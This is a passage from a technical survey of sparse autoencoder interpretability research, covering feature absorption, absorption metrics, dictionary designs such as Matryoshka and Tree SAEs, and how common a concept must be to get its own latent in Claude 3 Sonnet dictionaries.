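In these experiments, absorption produced a recognisable mismatch between encoder and decoder. The parent's latent subtracted the child's direction in its encoder but not its decoder, and the child's latent contained the parent's direction in its decoder but not its encoder. Forcing the encoder and decoder to share weights removed absorption from the toy model, but this does not show that it would work on a language model. Chanin and colleagues suggest that the mismatch might help to detect absorption, but caution that it may have other causes.

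### Why a latent for S missed "short"

Chanin and colleagues tested for absorption in Gemma-2-2B, using Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. They chose a first-letter task because its answers are easy to check. Each prompt gave a few solved examples, then a word whose first letter the model had to name. The researchers read the activations at that word, before the model began to answer.

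In one dictionary for layer 3, with an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a detector for "starts with S". Its F1 score is 0.81, and on a sample of S words it fired on every word except "short". A linear probe on the same activations classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it, so the activations did contain the first-letter information. Latent 1085 fired instead, which responds to variants of the word, such as "short" and "SHORT".

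Latent 1085 contributes roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510 would have. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly.

To check whether the model uses this contribution, the researchers did an ablation: they set one latent to zero and ran the rest of the model. They took the model's raw score for the correct letter, subtracted the average score of the other 25 letters, and recorded how far the difference fell. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back in so that inserting the SAE alone would not change the model's behaviour. Zeroing latent 1085 lowered the difference by more than 6, which cuts the odds of S against a typical wrong letter by a factor of at least 400. No other latent had an effect as large as 0.5.

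Deleting latent 1085 might also disrupt the answer for reasons unrelated to the letter S, since the latent probably carries most of the dictionary's information about the word "short". To test this, Chanin and colleagues removed the probe direction from the latent's decoder direction and repeated the ablation on what was left. The effect disappeared, so the model's answer depended on the part they had removed, even though that part accounts for only about 1.4% of the decoder direction's squared length (the cosine similarity is 0.12, and $0.12^2 = 0.0144$).

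This is convincing evidence for one word in one dictionary. A related experiment suggests how gaps like this in a latent's firing could affect attempts to control a model. Chanin and colleagues tried to make Gemma name the wrong first letter by zeroing the latent for the true letter and turning on the latent for another. This often worked in the best dictionaries, on layers 7 to 9, but the effect ranged from a complete change for some words to none for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, since zeroing the "S" latent does nothing to a word on which it never fired, but the experiment did not isolate absorption as the cause.

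### The absorption rate

To see how common such cases are, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate, which they compute for each letter in four steps.

1. Train a linear probe for the letter and keep the tokens that it correctly classifies as starting with that letter.
2. Find the main latents for the letter with the k-sparse probe, adding another latent as long as it raises F1 by more than 0.03. This prevents an ordinary split, such as uppercase and lowercase L, from counting as absorption.
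3. Collect the tokens on which none of the main latents fires, up to a random sample of 200.
4. Estimate the ablation effect of every latent on those tokens. A token counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and leads the runner-up by at least 1.0.

The rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens the probe got right. In the toy model with full absorption, it would be 20%.

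The thresholds came from inspecting examples, but the results don't seem to depend much on them. Chanin and colleagues say the F1 threshold works anywhere between 0.01 and 0.05, and the lead over the runner-up could be anywhere from 0.5 to 3. The similarity threshold is mainly a filter that takes little compute, as most absorbing latents they found had a similarity between 0.05 and 0.15.

The measured absorption rate is probably too low, by design. The metric excludes tokens where a main latent fires even weakly, so it misses partial absorption. It also excludes tokens where two latents share the absorbed direction and neither clearly dominates. The metric stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because from around layer 18 the model has already copied the first letter from the word to the position where it will write the answer, so ablating a latent at the word has little effect. Chanin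 and colleagues expect absorption to continue in later layers, but their method can't confirm it.

### How much absorption there is

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones and some they trained themselves on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It occurred with both L1 and TopK sparsity. The rate had no obvious pattern across layers and differed widely from letter to letter. It was higher in dictionaries with more latents or a lower L0.

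Both trends fit the toy model. A wider dictionary has more latents for individual words, and each can take over cases from the general latent. If the toy parent had three non-overlapping children of the same size, each with its own latent, the parent's recall would fall from 80% to 40%. With a lower L0, an SAE gains more from each latent it avoids using.

The general "a" latent regained its recall in the widest dictionaries of Peng and colleagues, but those dictionaries also had more active latents per text. This apparent counterexample is therefore compatible with the other result if the limit on active latents matters more than the width.

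Raising L0 alone isn't enough, though. In the Gemma Scope dictionaries, first-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall when L0 was low, and the reverse when it was high. The best F1 scores came at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. Even in those ranges, no dictionary matched the linear probe.

Most published absorption figures use a revised score from *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders. It replaces ablation with a direct calculation of how much each latent adds along the probe's direction. If the absorbing latents together add $A$ and the main latents add $M$, the score for an input is

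$$\frac{A}{A+M}$$

The benchmark averages this over the test inputs that the probe classifies correctly, counting inputs without absorption as zero. The calculation works at any layer and allows for several absorbing latents. It can also measure partial absorption, which *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes as a parent latent firing more weakly when an absorbing child fires. In the toy case where the parent's latent fired at 0.22, the formula gives about 0.78, while the original metric would record no absorption.

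*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B scored 36% on this benchmark at layer 10, 33% at layer 14 and 26% at layer 18, each with a spread of about 20 points either way. These numbers are large, but they are not the share of words that a latent misses, since partly absorbed inputs may contribute too. The paper also reports that these SAEs explained only 17% to 21% of the variance of the activations, so SAEs that explain more might score differently.

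The absorption score has had less scrutiny than some other SAE measures. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audits several SAEBench tests but leaves out absorption, on the grounds that it diagnoses one specific failure rather than measuring general quality.

### Misses with other causes

A latent can have poor recall without absorption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examines Indonesian verbs with the prefixes "ber-" and "meN-". A probe correctly classified some of these verbs by first letter when the main latent missed them. Absorption explained only 1 of the 84 misses for one prefix and 6 of the 243 for the other. The model represented the first letter of these verbs only weakly, so latents had little to detect.

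The paper also compares whole dictionaries by counting the cases in which the main latent for a letter misses a token but another latent associated with that letter fires. A latent counts as associated if the letter is at least five times as common among the tokens it fires on as among tokens in general. The share of such cases has a correlation of 0.95 with the absorption rate, compared with only 0.15 for the plain miss rate. Some very sparse dictionaries have no latent for a letter, so they miss many of its tokens without absorbing them. Low recall is therefore a reason to look for absorption, but confirming it requires finding the latent that fired instead.

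The same paper concludes that absorption occurs where two concepts overlap, with neither containing the other, and that the SAE represents the overlap with the more specific of the two. About half of the tokens on which absorbing latents fired did not start with the letter in question, whereas a latent for a child of "starts with S" would fire only on S words. The main latents also fired on wrong letters. In one TopK dictionary of about 4,000 latents, the main latent for S had a recall of 0.77 and a precision of 0.76, so nearly a quarter of its firings were on words that start with another letter.

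This corrects the usual description more than it refutes the mechanism. The toy experiment with imperfect co-occurrence already produced absorption without a strict hierarchy, and a merged latent improves sparsity just as much on the inputs that two concepts share. The correction does mean that listing a concept's obvious subcategories won't find every input on which its latent might fail.

### Beyond first letters

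Spelling is a convenient concept to study because its labels are certain and take no effort to collect, and the model can answer in a single token. It is an odd choice, though, if the aim is to understand which concepts a model is using. Few concepts of practical interest are as easy to label and test.

There is some evidence of absorption in more meaningful concepts. Dalili and Mahdavi measured it for families of concepts in GPT-2 and found less in their own dictionary than in standard SAEs. Their dictionary gives each feature a small subspace instead of a single direction. There seems to be no comparable measurement for a concept that matters to safety.

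The LessWrong post describes a latent for "deception" as an especially worrying case, because nobody has a complete set of true examples to check it against. If a dictionary had one latent for deception and another for phishing emails, the phishing latent could absorb the deception direction. The deception latent would then fail to fire on a phishing email, even though the model represents that email as deceptive. Absorption requires only sparsity and concepts that often occur together, so there is no obvious reason for deception to be exempt. This example is an extrapolation from results on spelling, however, and its implications for an audit depend on how often such absorption happens.

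### Another event with the same name

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for when absorption should occur, but it mainly uses the word in a different sense. In that sense, a dictionary has absorbed a family of concepts when the child concepts no longer have separate latents and only a shared parent latent remains. For example, a single "fruit" latent would replace the latents for apple, banana and pear.

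They give the parent a direction $v$ of length 1 and each child a direction $v + \alpha r_i$, where the $r_i$ are perpendicular to $v$ and to each other, and $\alpha$ sets how much the children differ from their parent. If $k$ children are present at once, the activation is $kv$ plus the sum of their $\alpha r_i$ terms. The training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active latent, however strongly it fires.

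A dictionary with a latent for each child reconstructs the activation exactly and pays $\lambda k$. A dictionary with only a parent latent pays $\lambda$ once, but it loses all the individual differences, which adds an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent latent is cheaper when $\lambda + \alpha^2 k$ is less than $\lambda k$, and the two costs are equal at

$$\lambda = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With three fruits present and $\alpha = 0.5$, this boundary is $0.25 \times 3/2 = 0.375$. Above it, the single "fruit" latent gives a lower loss. As $k$ grows, the boundary falls towards $\alpha^2$, because one parent latent replaces more child latents. With only one child present there is no boundary, because the parent latent doesn't reduce the number of active latents and still adds an error.

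| | Absorption in Chanin and colleagues | Absorption in Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| General latent | Survives, but misses some cases | Survives and covers the whole family |
| Specific latents | Survive and carry the general direction | Disappear |
| Reconstruction | Can stay perfect | Loses the differences between children |
| Children that must be present at once | One | At least two |

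The two events would mislead an auditor in opposite ways. If a general "fruit" latent had holes, a text about apples might seem unrelated to fruit. If a family had collapsed, the auditor could tell that the text was about fruit but not which fruit. Zhang and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't predict the kind of absorption Chanin and colleagues measured.

The formula works well on data built to match its assumptions. In 30 artificial settings, the point at which the parent latent began to give a lower loss for at least half of the samples was always within 5.3% of the prediction. This test compares the losses directly, so it mostly confirms the algebra. Trained SAEs came close to the prediction in 12 of 16 settings, and in the other four they kept a parent latent alongside some child latents.

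The evidence from a real language model is more mixed. Zhang and colleagues stated in advance that they expected a correlation of −0.6 or lower between the predicted boundary and the amount of collapse across 50 families of nouns in Pythia 160M. The correlation was +0.41. They traced much of the problem to their measure, which depended on family size. They then developed a new measure, based on how closely the decoder directions match the parent and its children, and finalized it before testing it on families they hadn't used. It gave correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11, which randomly assembled families did not reproduce. Using new families made this a fair test of the new measure, but it was a second attempt and covered only one small model.

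The two meanings of "absorption" matter when researchers claim that a new dictionary design reduces it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones. The published improvements for that design concern general latents that skip some of their cases, so we can't infer from them whether whole families have collapsed.

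## Dictionary designs that try to prevent splitting and absorption

The toy model with one parent and one child suggests that absorption is a fault of a particular training objective rather than a consequence of sparse coding itself. A sparse and accurate dictionary without absorption exists for that data, but training finds one with absorption because its loss is slightly lower.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, trace this preference to L1 and TopK enforcing sparsity on one input at a time. The loss does not reward a dictionary for using the same latent for the same concept on every input. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, similarly blame "myopic training objectives". If they are right, changing the loss should reduce splitting and absorption.

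### The Matryoshka SAE

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, is a set of dictionaries in which each larger one contains all the smaller ones. Bussmann and colleagues put 65,536 latents in a fixed order and used the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 as the five dictionaries.

1. The encoder computes every latent once, and batch TopK keeps the strongest.
2. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the first 2,048 latents alone, and the squared error goes into the loss.
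3. The decoder adds the latents up to the next cut-off and rebuilds the activation again, which gives a second error. This continues until all the latents are in use.
4. Training lowers the sum of the five errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of cut-offs and $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. (A further term revives dead latents.)

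The first 2,048 latents affect all five reconstruction errors, while the last 34,816 affect only one. A latent that is useful on many inputs therefore lowers the loss most if it comes early. Suppose "starts with S" is in the first group and "short" is in the last. If the S latent doesn't fire on "short", the first four reconstructions lose the S direction, and the "short" latent can't restore it because those reconstructions don't include that latent.

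In the toy model, suppose the inner dictionary contains only the parent's latent and the outer one also contains the child's. If the parent's latent fires whenever the parent is present, the inner reconstruction misses only the child, for an average squared error of 0.05. With full absorption, it misses both features on inputs where the child is present, and the error doubles to 0.10. Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty by about 0.029λ, so it now lowers the total loss only if λ is above about 1.7.

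By the same reasoning, the protection works only between groups. If a general latent and a specific one are both among the last 34,816, they enter the same reconstruction, so the extra errors don't discourage absorption. This could matter for a general concept that is fairly rare.

Bussmann and colleagues first tested Matryoshka SAEs on artificial data with a tree of 20 features, where parent features stayed active alongside their children. They then tested them on a small model trained on children's stories. In a standard dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In a standard dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", but its latent for female names still fired on both.

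The main test used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption score of 0.05 on the first-letter task, compared with 0.49 for a standard batch TopK SAE. Splitting also fell, from three latents per letter to one. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train, which are small drawbacks for a researcher who wants reliable general latents.

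### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

The inner dictionaries can also go wrong because they are too narrow. Gemma's activations at this layer have 2,304 dimensions, so the first 2,048 latents can't include one for every feature the model represents. According to *Feature Hedging*, when a dictionary is too narrow to represent both of two correlated features, a latent for one also takes on part of the other's direction.

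In one of its experiments, the second feature appeared in 20% of inputs that contained the first and in 10% of those that did not. A narrow SAE trained with an L1 coefficient of 0.001 mixed the two features, but one trained with a coefficient of 0.1 did not. When an SAE had enough latents for both features, it learned the true features.

In the toy parent and child example, an inner dictionary with only one latent and no sparsity penalty reconstructs best when the latent's direction is tilted about 13 degrees from the parent's towards the child's. This tilt lowers the average squared error from 0.050 to 0.038, but it also makes the latent add a little of the child's direction when only the parent is present. In data where the child sometimes appears alone, the latent would also fire weakly on those inputs, at about 0.23, which could count as a false detection. The outer reconstruction counteracts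 the tilt, so a trained Matryoshka SAE should have less of it.

A wider dictionary tends to have more absorption and less hedging, and a Matryoshka SAE contains both wide and narrow dictionaries. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports a toy test with 24 true features, a third of which had two parents. A standard SAE recovered all 24, while a Matryoshka SAE at matched sparsity recovered 19. This shows that the nested loss can make a dictionary worse on some data, though it doesn't identify hedging as the cause. Nesting also doesn't guarantee the same latents across training runs or sparsity levels, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes.

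### Building the hierarchy into the dictionary

A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents but doesn't record which specific latent belongs to which general one. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, build those links in. They arrange the latents in two or four layers and assign each latent either a parent in an earlier layer or no parent. A child's activation becomes zero unless its parent also fires:

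$$f_c^* = \begin{cases} f_c & \text{if } f_p^* > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The loss sums reconstruction errors layer by layer, much as in a Matryoshka SAE. Training periodically moves dead children to parents that fire often or whose inputs the SAE reconstructs badly.

The rule prevents a child latent from fully absorbing its assigned parent, because the child can't fire unless the parent does. However, the parent can still fire very weakly. Each latent also has only one parent, so if the parent of a "short" latent is a latent for words about size, the "short" latent can still absorb "starts with S".

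Cao and colleagues tested the design on GPT-2 Small, mostly with 24,000 latents. Absorption and splitting were about as low as with a Matryoshka SAE, and reconstruction was better than with either a Matryoshka or a TopK SAE. The main drawback was that many latents were dead, which they attribute to the rigid tree.

They also showed that a parent firing whenever its child fires is weak evidence of a real hierarchy. One latent responded mainly to words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but was also faintly active on "Republican" and "Democrat". The usual co-firing test therefore classed it as the parent of a latent for those two words. So a general latent can seem to have no gaps even though its weak firings are unrelated to its label.

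*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) takes a different approach to hierarchy by applying matching pursuit to SAEs. Matching pursuit picks the latent that best explains the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what is left. In the comparison by Cao and colleagues, it reconstructed activations better than the other designs tested but did worse than plain TopK on both absorption and splitting.

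### Latents with several parents

The adaptive graph SAE of Shen and colleagues allows a latent to have any number of parents. Training alternates between inferring the parent-child links from the current dictionary and updating the dictionary based on those links. A set of latents qualifies as a child's parents if all of them usually fire when the child does, their combined contribution resembles the child's, and adding the child to them still improves the reconstruction.

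The revision reverses absorption directly. It splits the child's decoder direction into the part that lies along its parents and a remainder $r_c$. With one parent,

$$d_c = \delta d_p + r_c$$

where $\delta$ measures how much of the parent's direction the child contains. Training then moves that part back to the parent. In the toy model with full absorption, the child's latent fires at 1.41 along a mixture of parent and child, with $\delta = 0.71$. Moving the shared part gives the parent an activation of $0.71 \times 1.41 = 1$ and leaves the child with 1 along its own direction, which is the correct answer.

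The difficulty is finding the parent. A parent that never fires alongside its child fails the first condition, so the worst absorption is the hardest to repair. This may be one reason a single round of the procedure on a finished SAE lowered its absorption score only from 42% to 28%. Variance explained hardly changed.

Shen and colleagues also compared five designs on layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, including HSAE, another design in which each child has one parent. The last column gives the share of sampled parent–child links that met three criteria: the link held on new text, the child contributed to the reconstruction, and a language model rated the link as sensible based on the labels.

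| Design | Absorption score | Variance explained | L0 | Links passing all checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard batch TopK | 51.4% | 66.8% | 50 | 41% |
| Matryoshka | 12.7% | 68.0% | 50 | 25% |
| HSAE | 10.2% | 66.5% | 50 | 51% |
| Adaptive graph | 9.2% | 67.0% | 50 | 70% |
| Tree SAE | 5.1% | 66.3% | 41 | 19% |

All four alternatives cut absorption by at least three quarters, with little change in variance explained. Their ranking is less certain. Shen and colleagues discount the Tree SAE's low absorption score because its L0 is lower, but Chanin and colleagues found more absorption at lower L0 in standard SAEs, which makes the score more impressive. The link checks also resemble the conditions that the adaptive graph SAE uses to choose its links, so they may favour it even on separate data. The Tree SAE's results show that a dictionary can have very little absorption and still have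 a mostly meaningless hierarchy.

### Penalizing latents that overlap

Jin and colleagues leave the dictionary without a hierarchy and add a penalty, C²R, that depends on a whole batch of inputs. For each latent $i$, they find the latent $j$ with the most similar decoder direction. With $M$ latents, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{C^2R} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_i \rho_i^2 \left( \lVert Z_i \rVert + \lVert Z_j \rVert \right)$$

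where $\rho_i$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions (or zero if negative), and $\lVert Z_i \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of latent $i$'s squared activations over the batch.

The square root reverses the L1 penalty's bias toward full absorption. For example, if 100 inputs from the toy model include 20 with the parent alone and 5 with both features, full absorption lowers the L1 penalty but raises the bracketed sum from $\sqrt{25} + \sqrt{5} = 7.24$ to $\sqrt{20} + \sqrt{10} = 7.63$.

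That sum isn't enough on its own, because it reaches its minimum of 7.07 when the absorption is partial, at about one third. The weight $\rho_i^2$ corrects this because it is zero when the two directions are perpendicular, so the solution with no absorption has no penalty. The proof by Jin and colleagues covers only the bracketed sum, and only above a certain degree of absorption. In a trained dictionary, 88.1% of 4,555 absorbing pairs met the proof's condition.

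On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents, the penalty reduced absorption and splitting compared with a standard batch TopK SAE while preserving reconstruction. A Matryoshka SAE had even less of both, but was the only design in the comparison whose reconstruction was noticeably worse. Jin and colleagues also report low absorption and intact reconstruction on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B. They chose the penalty's strength to balance absorption against reconstruction, because a higher setting reduced absorption further but began to damage reconstruction. They warn that the penalty may suppress real distinctions between features that happen to have similar directions.

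The effect of a Matryoshka SAE on reconstruction therefore varies between studies. Bussmann and colleagues found that variance explained fell by two percentage points, Jin and colleagues found a clear loss on other reconstruction measures, and Shen and colleagues found that variance explained rose slightly. The studies used different training text and cut-offs, so no single figure will apply everywhere.

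### When the general latent fires too weakly

Most of these designs aim to keep the general latent firing, but how strongly it fires also matters. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested six kinds of SAE on image representations from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4 E2B. They grouped latents into parents and children, mostly by how often the latents fired together, and checked whether stronger evidence for a child came with stronger evidence for its parent.

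The parent often fired more weakly as the child's activation grew, a partial form of absorption called soft absorption. Matryoshka SAEs reduced full absorption but remained prone to soft absorption. A detection threshold on the parent could therefore miss the clearest examples of a concept, since the child may fire most strongly on those.

Most of the hierarchies had only two levels. The exception was a Matryoshka variant that nests different numbers of active latents rather than different dictionary sizes. It grouped roosters, hens and eggs under chickens, and chickens under birds. It also put angels with the birds, and swimming pools with billiard tables under "pool". CLIP learned from images paired with text, so the shared word probably explains the "pool" grouping.

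*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) imposes a hierarchy in which parent and child latents always fire together. This design did worse on these images. Its "children" were often broader than their parents or had no clear meaning, and soft absorption persisted. The result may not carry over to text, since the tests used images and an automatic measure of how specific each latent was.

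### What a new loss leaves unsolved

The encoder may also cause part of the problem. A standard encoder computes all its latents in a single pass, whereas *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) runs a separate search on each input for a good sparse combination. On artificial data, this method recovered the true dictionary almost perfectly in all 16 settings. A TopK SAE's average similarity to the true directions fell from 0.98 with about 3,000 features to 0.18 with about 12,000, even when all features were equally common. But the features in this data occurred independently, so the experiment didn't test for absorption. The search also uses an L1 penalty, which still favours a merged latent if the dictionary contains one.

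Some limits come from the SAE's form rather than its training. A ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* proves that even several such latents together can't isolate a concept exactly if other inputs lie between its examples. This problem is especially likely for a child concept surrounded by its parent's other examples, and neither a wider SAE nor a better loss would fix it.

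Every design also needs a suitable number of active latents (L0). *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that an incorrect L0 leads to incorrect features. The batch TopK toy experiment, for example, produced absorption when the cap was only slightly too low. Researchers comparing designs on real models choose an L0 such as 40, 50 or 100 without knowing how many features are present. A design that does well at one setting could therefore be compensating for a cap that is too low.

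None of these papers measures absorption in a frontier model. Their absorption results on language models come from small open models, ranging from GPT-2 Small to the two 8-billion-parameter models in the C²R tests, and nearly all concern first letters. The widest dictionaries had 65,536 latents, about one five-hundredth of the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues found that most Matryoshka scores held steady or improved between 4,000 and 65,000 latents, but a dictionary with tens of millions of latents would contain far more specific latents that could absorb a general one.

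## How common a concept must be to get its own latent

A better loss can keep a general latent from missing cases, but it doesn't help with a concept that has no latent. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues measured how common a concept has to be before an SAE learns a latent for it. They searched the three SAEs they had trained on Claude 3 Sonnet for latents representing several hundred familiar things.

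### Looking up concepts in a dictionary

Templeton and colleagues used 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts that a single word names with little ambiguity, and included both common and very rare words.

1. Give Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt that ends with the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and record which latents fire on the final token.
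2. Take the five latents that fire most strongly, and have Sonnet write an explanation of what each one fires on.
3. Ask a person whether any of the five explanations names the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing the latent responds to.

The last step needs a rule for borderline cases. A latent doesn't count as one for Feynman if its explanation mentions mid-20th-century physicists "such as Richard Feynman", but it narrowly qualifies if the explanation mentions them and adds "especially Richard Feynman".

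To estimate how common each concept is, the researchers counted its name in a body of text similar to the SAEs' training data.

The researchers also found missing latents without relying on word counts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, and could name tens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in the 34-million-latent dictionary. About 13 of the 32 boroughs therefore had no latent that the test could find.

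### One over the number of alive latents

Chemical elements that appear often in the training text almost always had a latent, while those that appear rarely or not at all did not. The other categories followed the same pattern, with a similar cut-off. Templeton and colleagues found that, in each dictionary, a concept became more likely than not to have a latent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents.

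| Width | Dead latents | Alive latents | One over the alive latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

Multiplying each concept's frequency by the number of alive latents put the results for the three dictionaries on roughly the same S-shaped curve.

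The threshold fell about elevenfold, which is good evidence that wider dictionaries cover new concepts. If every concept had split at the same rate as San Francisco, the threshold wouldn't have moved.

Templeton and colleagues extend the rule to rarer concepts. An SAE should need on the order of a billion alive latents to have one dedicated to a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. If 65% of its latents were dead, it would need about 2.9 billion in total. The training text would also have to grow in proportion to the number of latents, assuming that an SAE must see each concept some fixed number of times to learn it.

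Even with a dictionary of that size, the concept would have only about an even chance of having a latent. If the chances for ten such concepts were independent, the probability that all of them had latents would be about one in a thousand.

### How far the rule stretches

Why should the threshold be close to one over the number of latents? Templeton and colleagues suggest, as speculation, that it reflects Zipf's law. The argument can be made explicit. Suppose that the $n$th most common concept has frequency

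$$f_n = \frac{C}{n^{\alpha}}$$

where $\alpha = 1$ gives Zipf's law. Suppose also that a dictionary with $N$ alive latents has one for each of the $N$ most common concepts. The rarest concept with a latent then has frequency $C/N^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $C$ a little below 1, this is the rule they found.

The estimate of a billion latents is sensitive to the exponent $\alpha$. The three dictionaries cover an elevenfold range of alive latents, and a billion is 85 times the largest. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need about half a billion alive latents if the true exponent beyond the largest dictionary were 1.2, and about three billion if it were 0.8. The estimate's order of magnitude is probably right if nothing else changes, but three dictionaries for one model are too few to make it more precise.

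### Too few latents or too little training

The dead latents are evidence against the derivation's assumption that rare concepts lack latents because the dictionary is too small, with its $N$ latents taken by the $N$ most common concepts. The largest dictionary had almost 22 million latents that never fired on the test sample, so it had room for more concepts, but training still left many concepts rarer than one in 12 million tokens without a latent.

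A researcher sets the width of a dictionary, but the number of alive latents depends on how training goes. Both the alive count and the threshold could therefore result from how much text the SAE was trained on and how well it learned from that text. If so, adding latents without more or better training would mostly add dead ones.

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) explains why rare concepts are slow to learn. If a feature is active with probability $\rho$, the average update to its decoder direction after each training batch is proportional to $\rho$, so a feature that is a thousand times rarer gets an average update a thousandth the size.

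Adam, the algorithm used to train many SAEs, rescales the updates, which partly compensates for the slower learning of rare concepts. Under simplifying assumptions, the paper shows that even with Adam, Zipf-like frequencies with exponent $\alpha$ leave a condition number of at least $K^{\alpha/2}$ for $K$ features. The condition number compares the steepest direction of the loss with the flattest, and when it is large, learning is much slower in some directions than in others. For a million features with $\alpha = 1$, it would be at least 1,000.

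Templeton and colleagues may have added to the problem by how they divided their computing budget. They chose the number of training steps for the largest dictionary to minimize loss for a fixed budget. In their tests, the best width grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps, so following this recipe gives each latent less training text as the budget grows. The recipe also minimizes an average loss, to which a concept seen once in 12 million tokens contributes almost nothing. A researcher who cares mainly about rare concepts might do better with fewer latents and longer training.

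The alive count is uncertain because some latents counted as dead may just be rare. A latent that fires once in 12 million tokens, roughly the threshold for the largest dictionary, has about a 43% chance of not firing at all in the test sample. The error is probably smaller than this suggests, because a latent for a concept often fires on several tokens around the concept's name. But counting the alive latents in a billion-latent dictionary would require a sample of several billion tokens.

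### Rare for the model or rare for the dictionary

A concept's frequency could matter at two stages. Claude might represent a concept poorly because the concept was rare in Claude's training text, or the SAE might get too few examples to learn a latent for a concept that Claude represents well. Templeton and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations because they trained the SAEs on text very similar to Claude's training text.

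If the threshold depends only on the SAE's training text, researchers can lower it for a chosen concept by adding more text about that concept. If it also depends on the model's training text, this may not work, because the model may have no clean direction for the SAE to find.

Peng and colleagues tested how an SAE's training data affects its latents by changing the data while keeping the model fixed. They trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents for their two embedding models on five collections of text. One comparison paired a dictionary trained on datasets built on Wikipedia with one trained on datasets that were not. Depending on the pair, 26% to 59% of the latents matched, and latents that fired often on both collections were more likely to have a match.

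So the text used to train the SAE seems to affect which latents it learns. But the test doesn't show how much of the mismatch came from the text, since dictionaries differ between training runs even on identical data. It also doesn't show whether frequency in the *model's* training text has a separate effect.

### What the lookup test can miss

The word counts are rough. The researchers searched for each name with a space on either side, which counts every use of "lead" as a mention of the metal and misses plurals, translations, and names followed by a comma or a full stop. Many of the latents respond to a concept in several languages, so a count of English names can understate how often the concept appeared in the SAE's training data. These errors matter little for the overall pattern because the frequencies vary so widely, but they could easily shift a threshold that is only "slightly"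 below one over the number of alive latents.

The lookup can also miss latents, because as many as 300 may be active on a token and the test covers only the top five. A latent for a borough could rank sixth, or fire on an earlier token of the name. But the standard for a match is low. A latent for part of a concept counts, and the test doesn't measure recall on ordinary text, so a latent with absorption gaps would pass as long as it fired on one short prompt containing the concept's name.

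Several latents can jointly specify a concept, as with New York City, so a missing latent doesn't mean missing information either. Templeton and colleagues take the boroughs without latents as a sign that Claude contains many more features than they found, which larger dictionaries might extract. But the lookup test can't distinguish a feature that the SAE missed from one that never existed, which weakens this inference. Claude might represent some boroughs only as combinations of other features, in which case no larger dictionary would find a separate direction for them.

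For a safety auditor, the choice of concepts is probably the biggest limitation. An auditor can estimate how often text mentions zinc by searching for the word. But most deceptive text doesn't contain the word "deception", so the auditor can't use the same method to determine whether deception is above or below the threshold.

### Long tails in artificial data

With artificial data, researchers know the true list of features and can check what an SAE missed. Choi and colleagues built activations with 768 dimensions from between 3,072 and 12,288 true directions, about 60 of them active at a time. They varied the Zipf exponent from 0, where all directions are equally common, to 1. They then paired latents with true directions and averaged the cosine similarities. These are the scores for a TopK SAE:

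| Zipf exponent | 3,072 directions | 6,144 | 9,216 | 12,288 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.36 |

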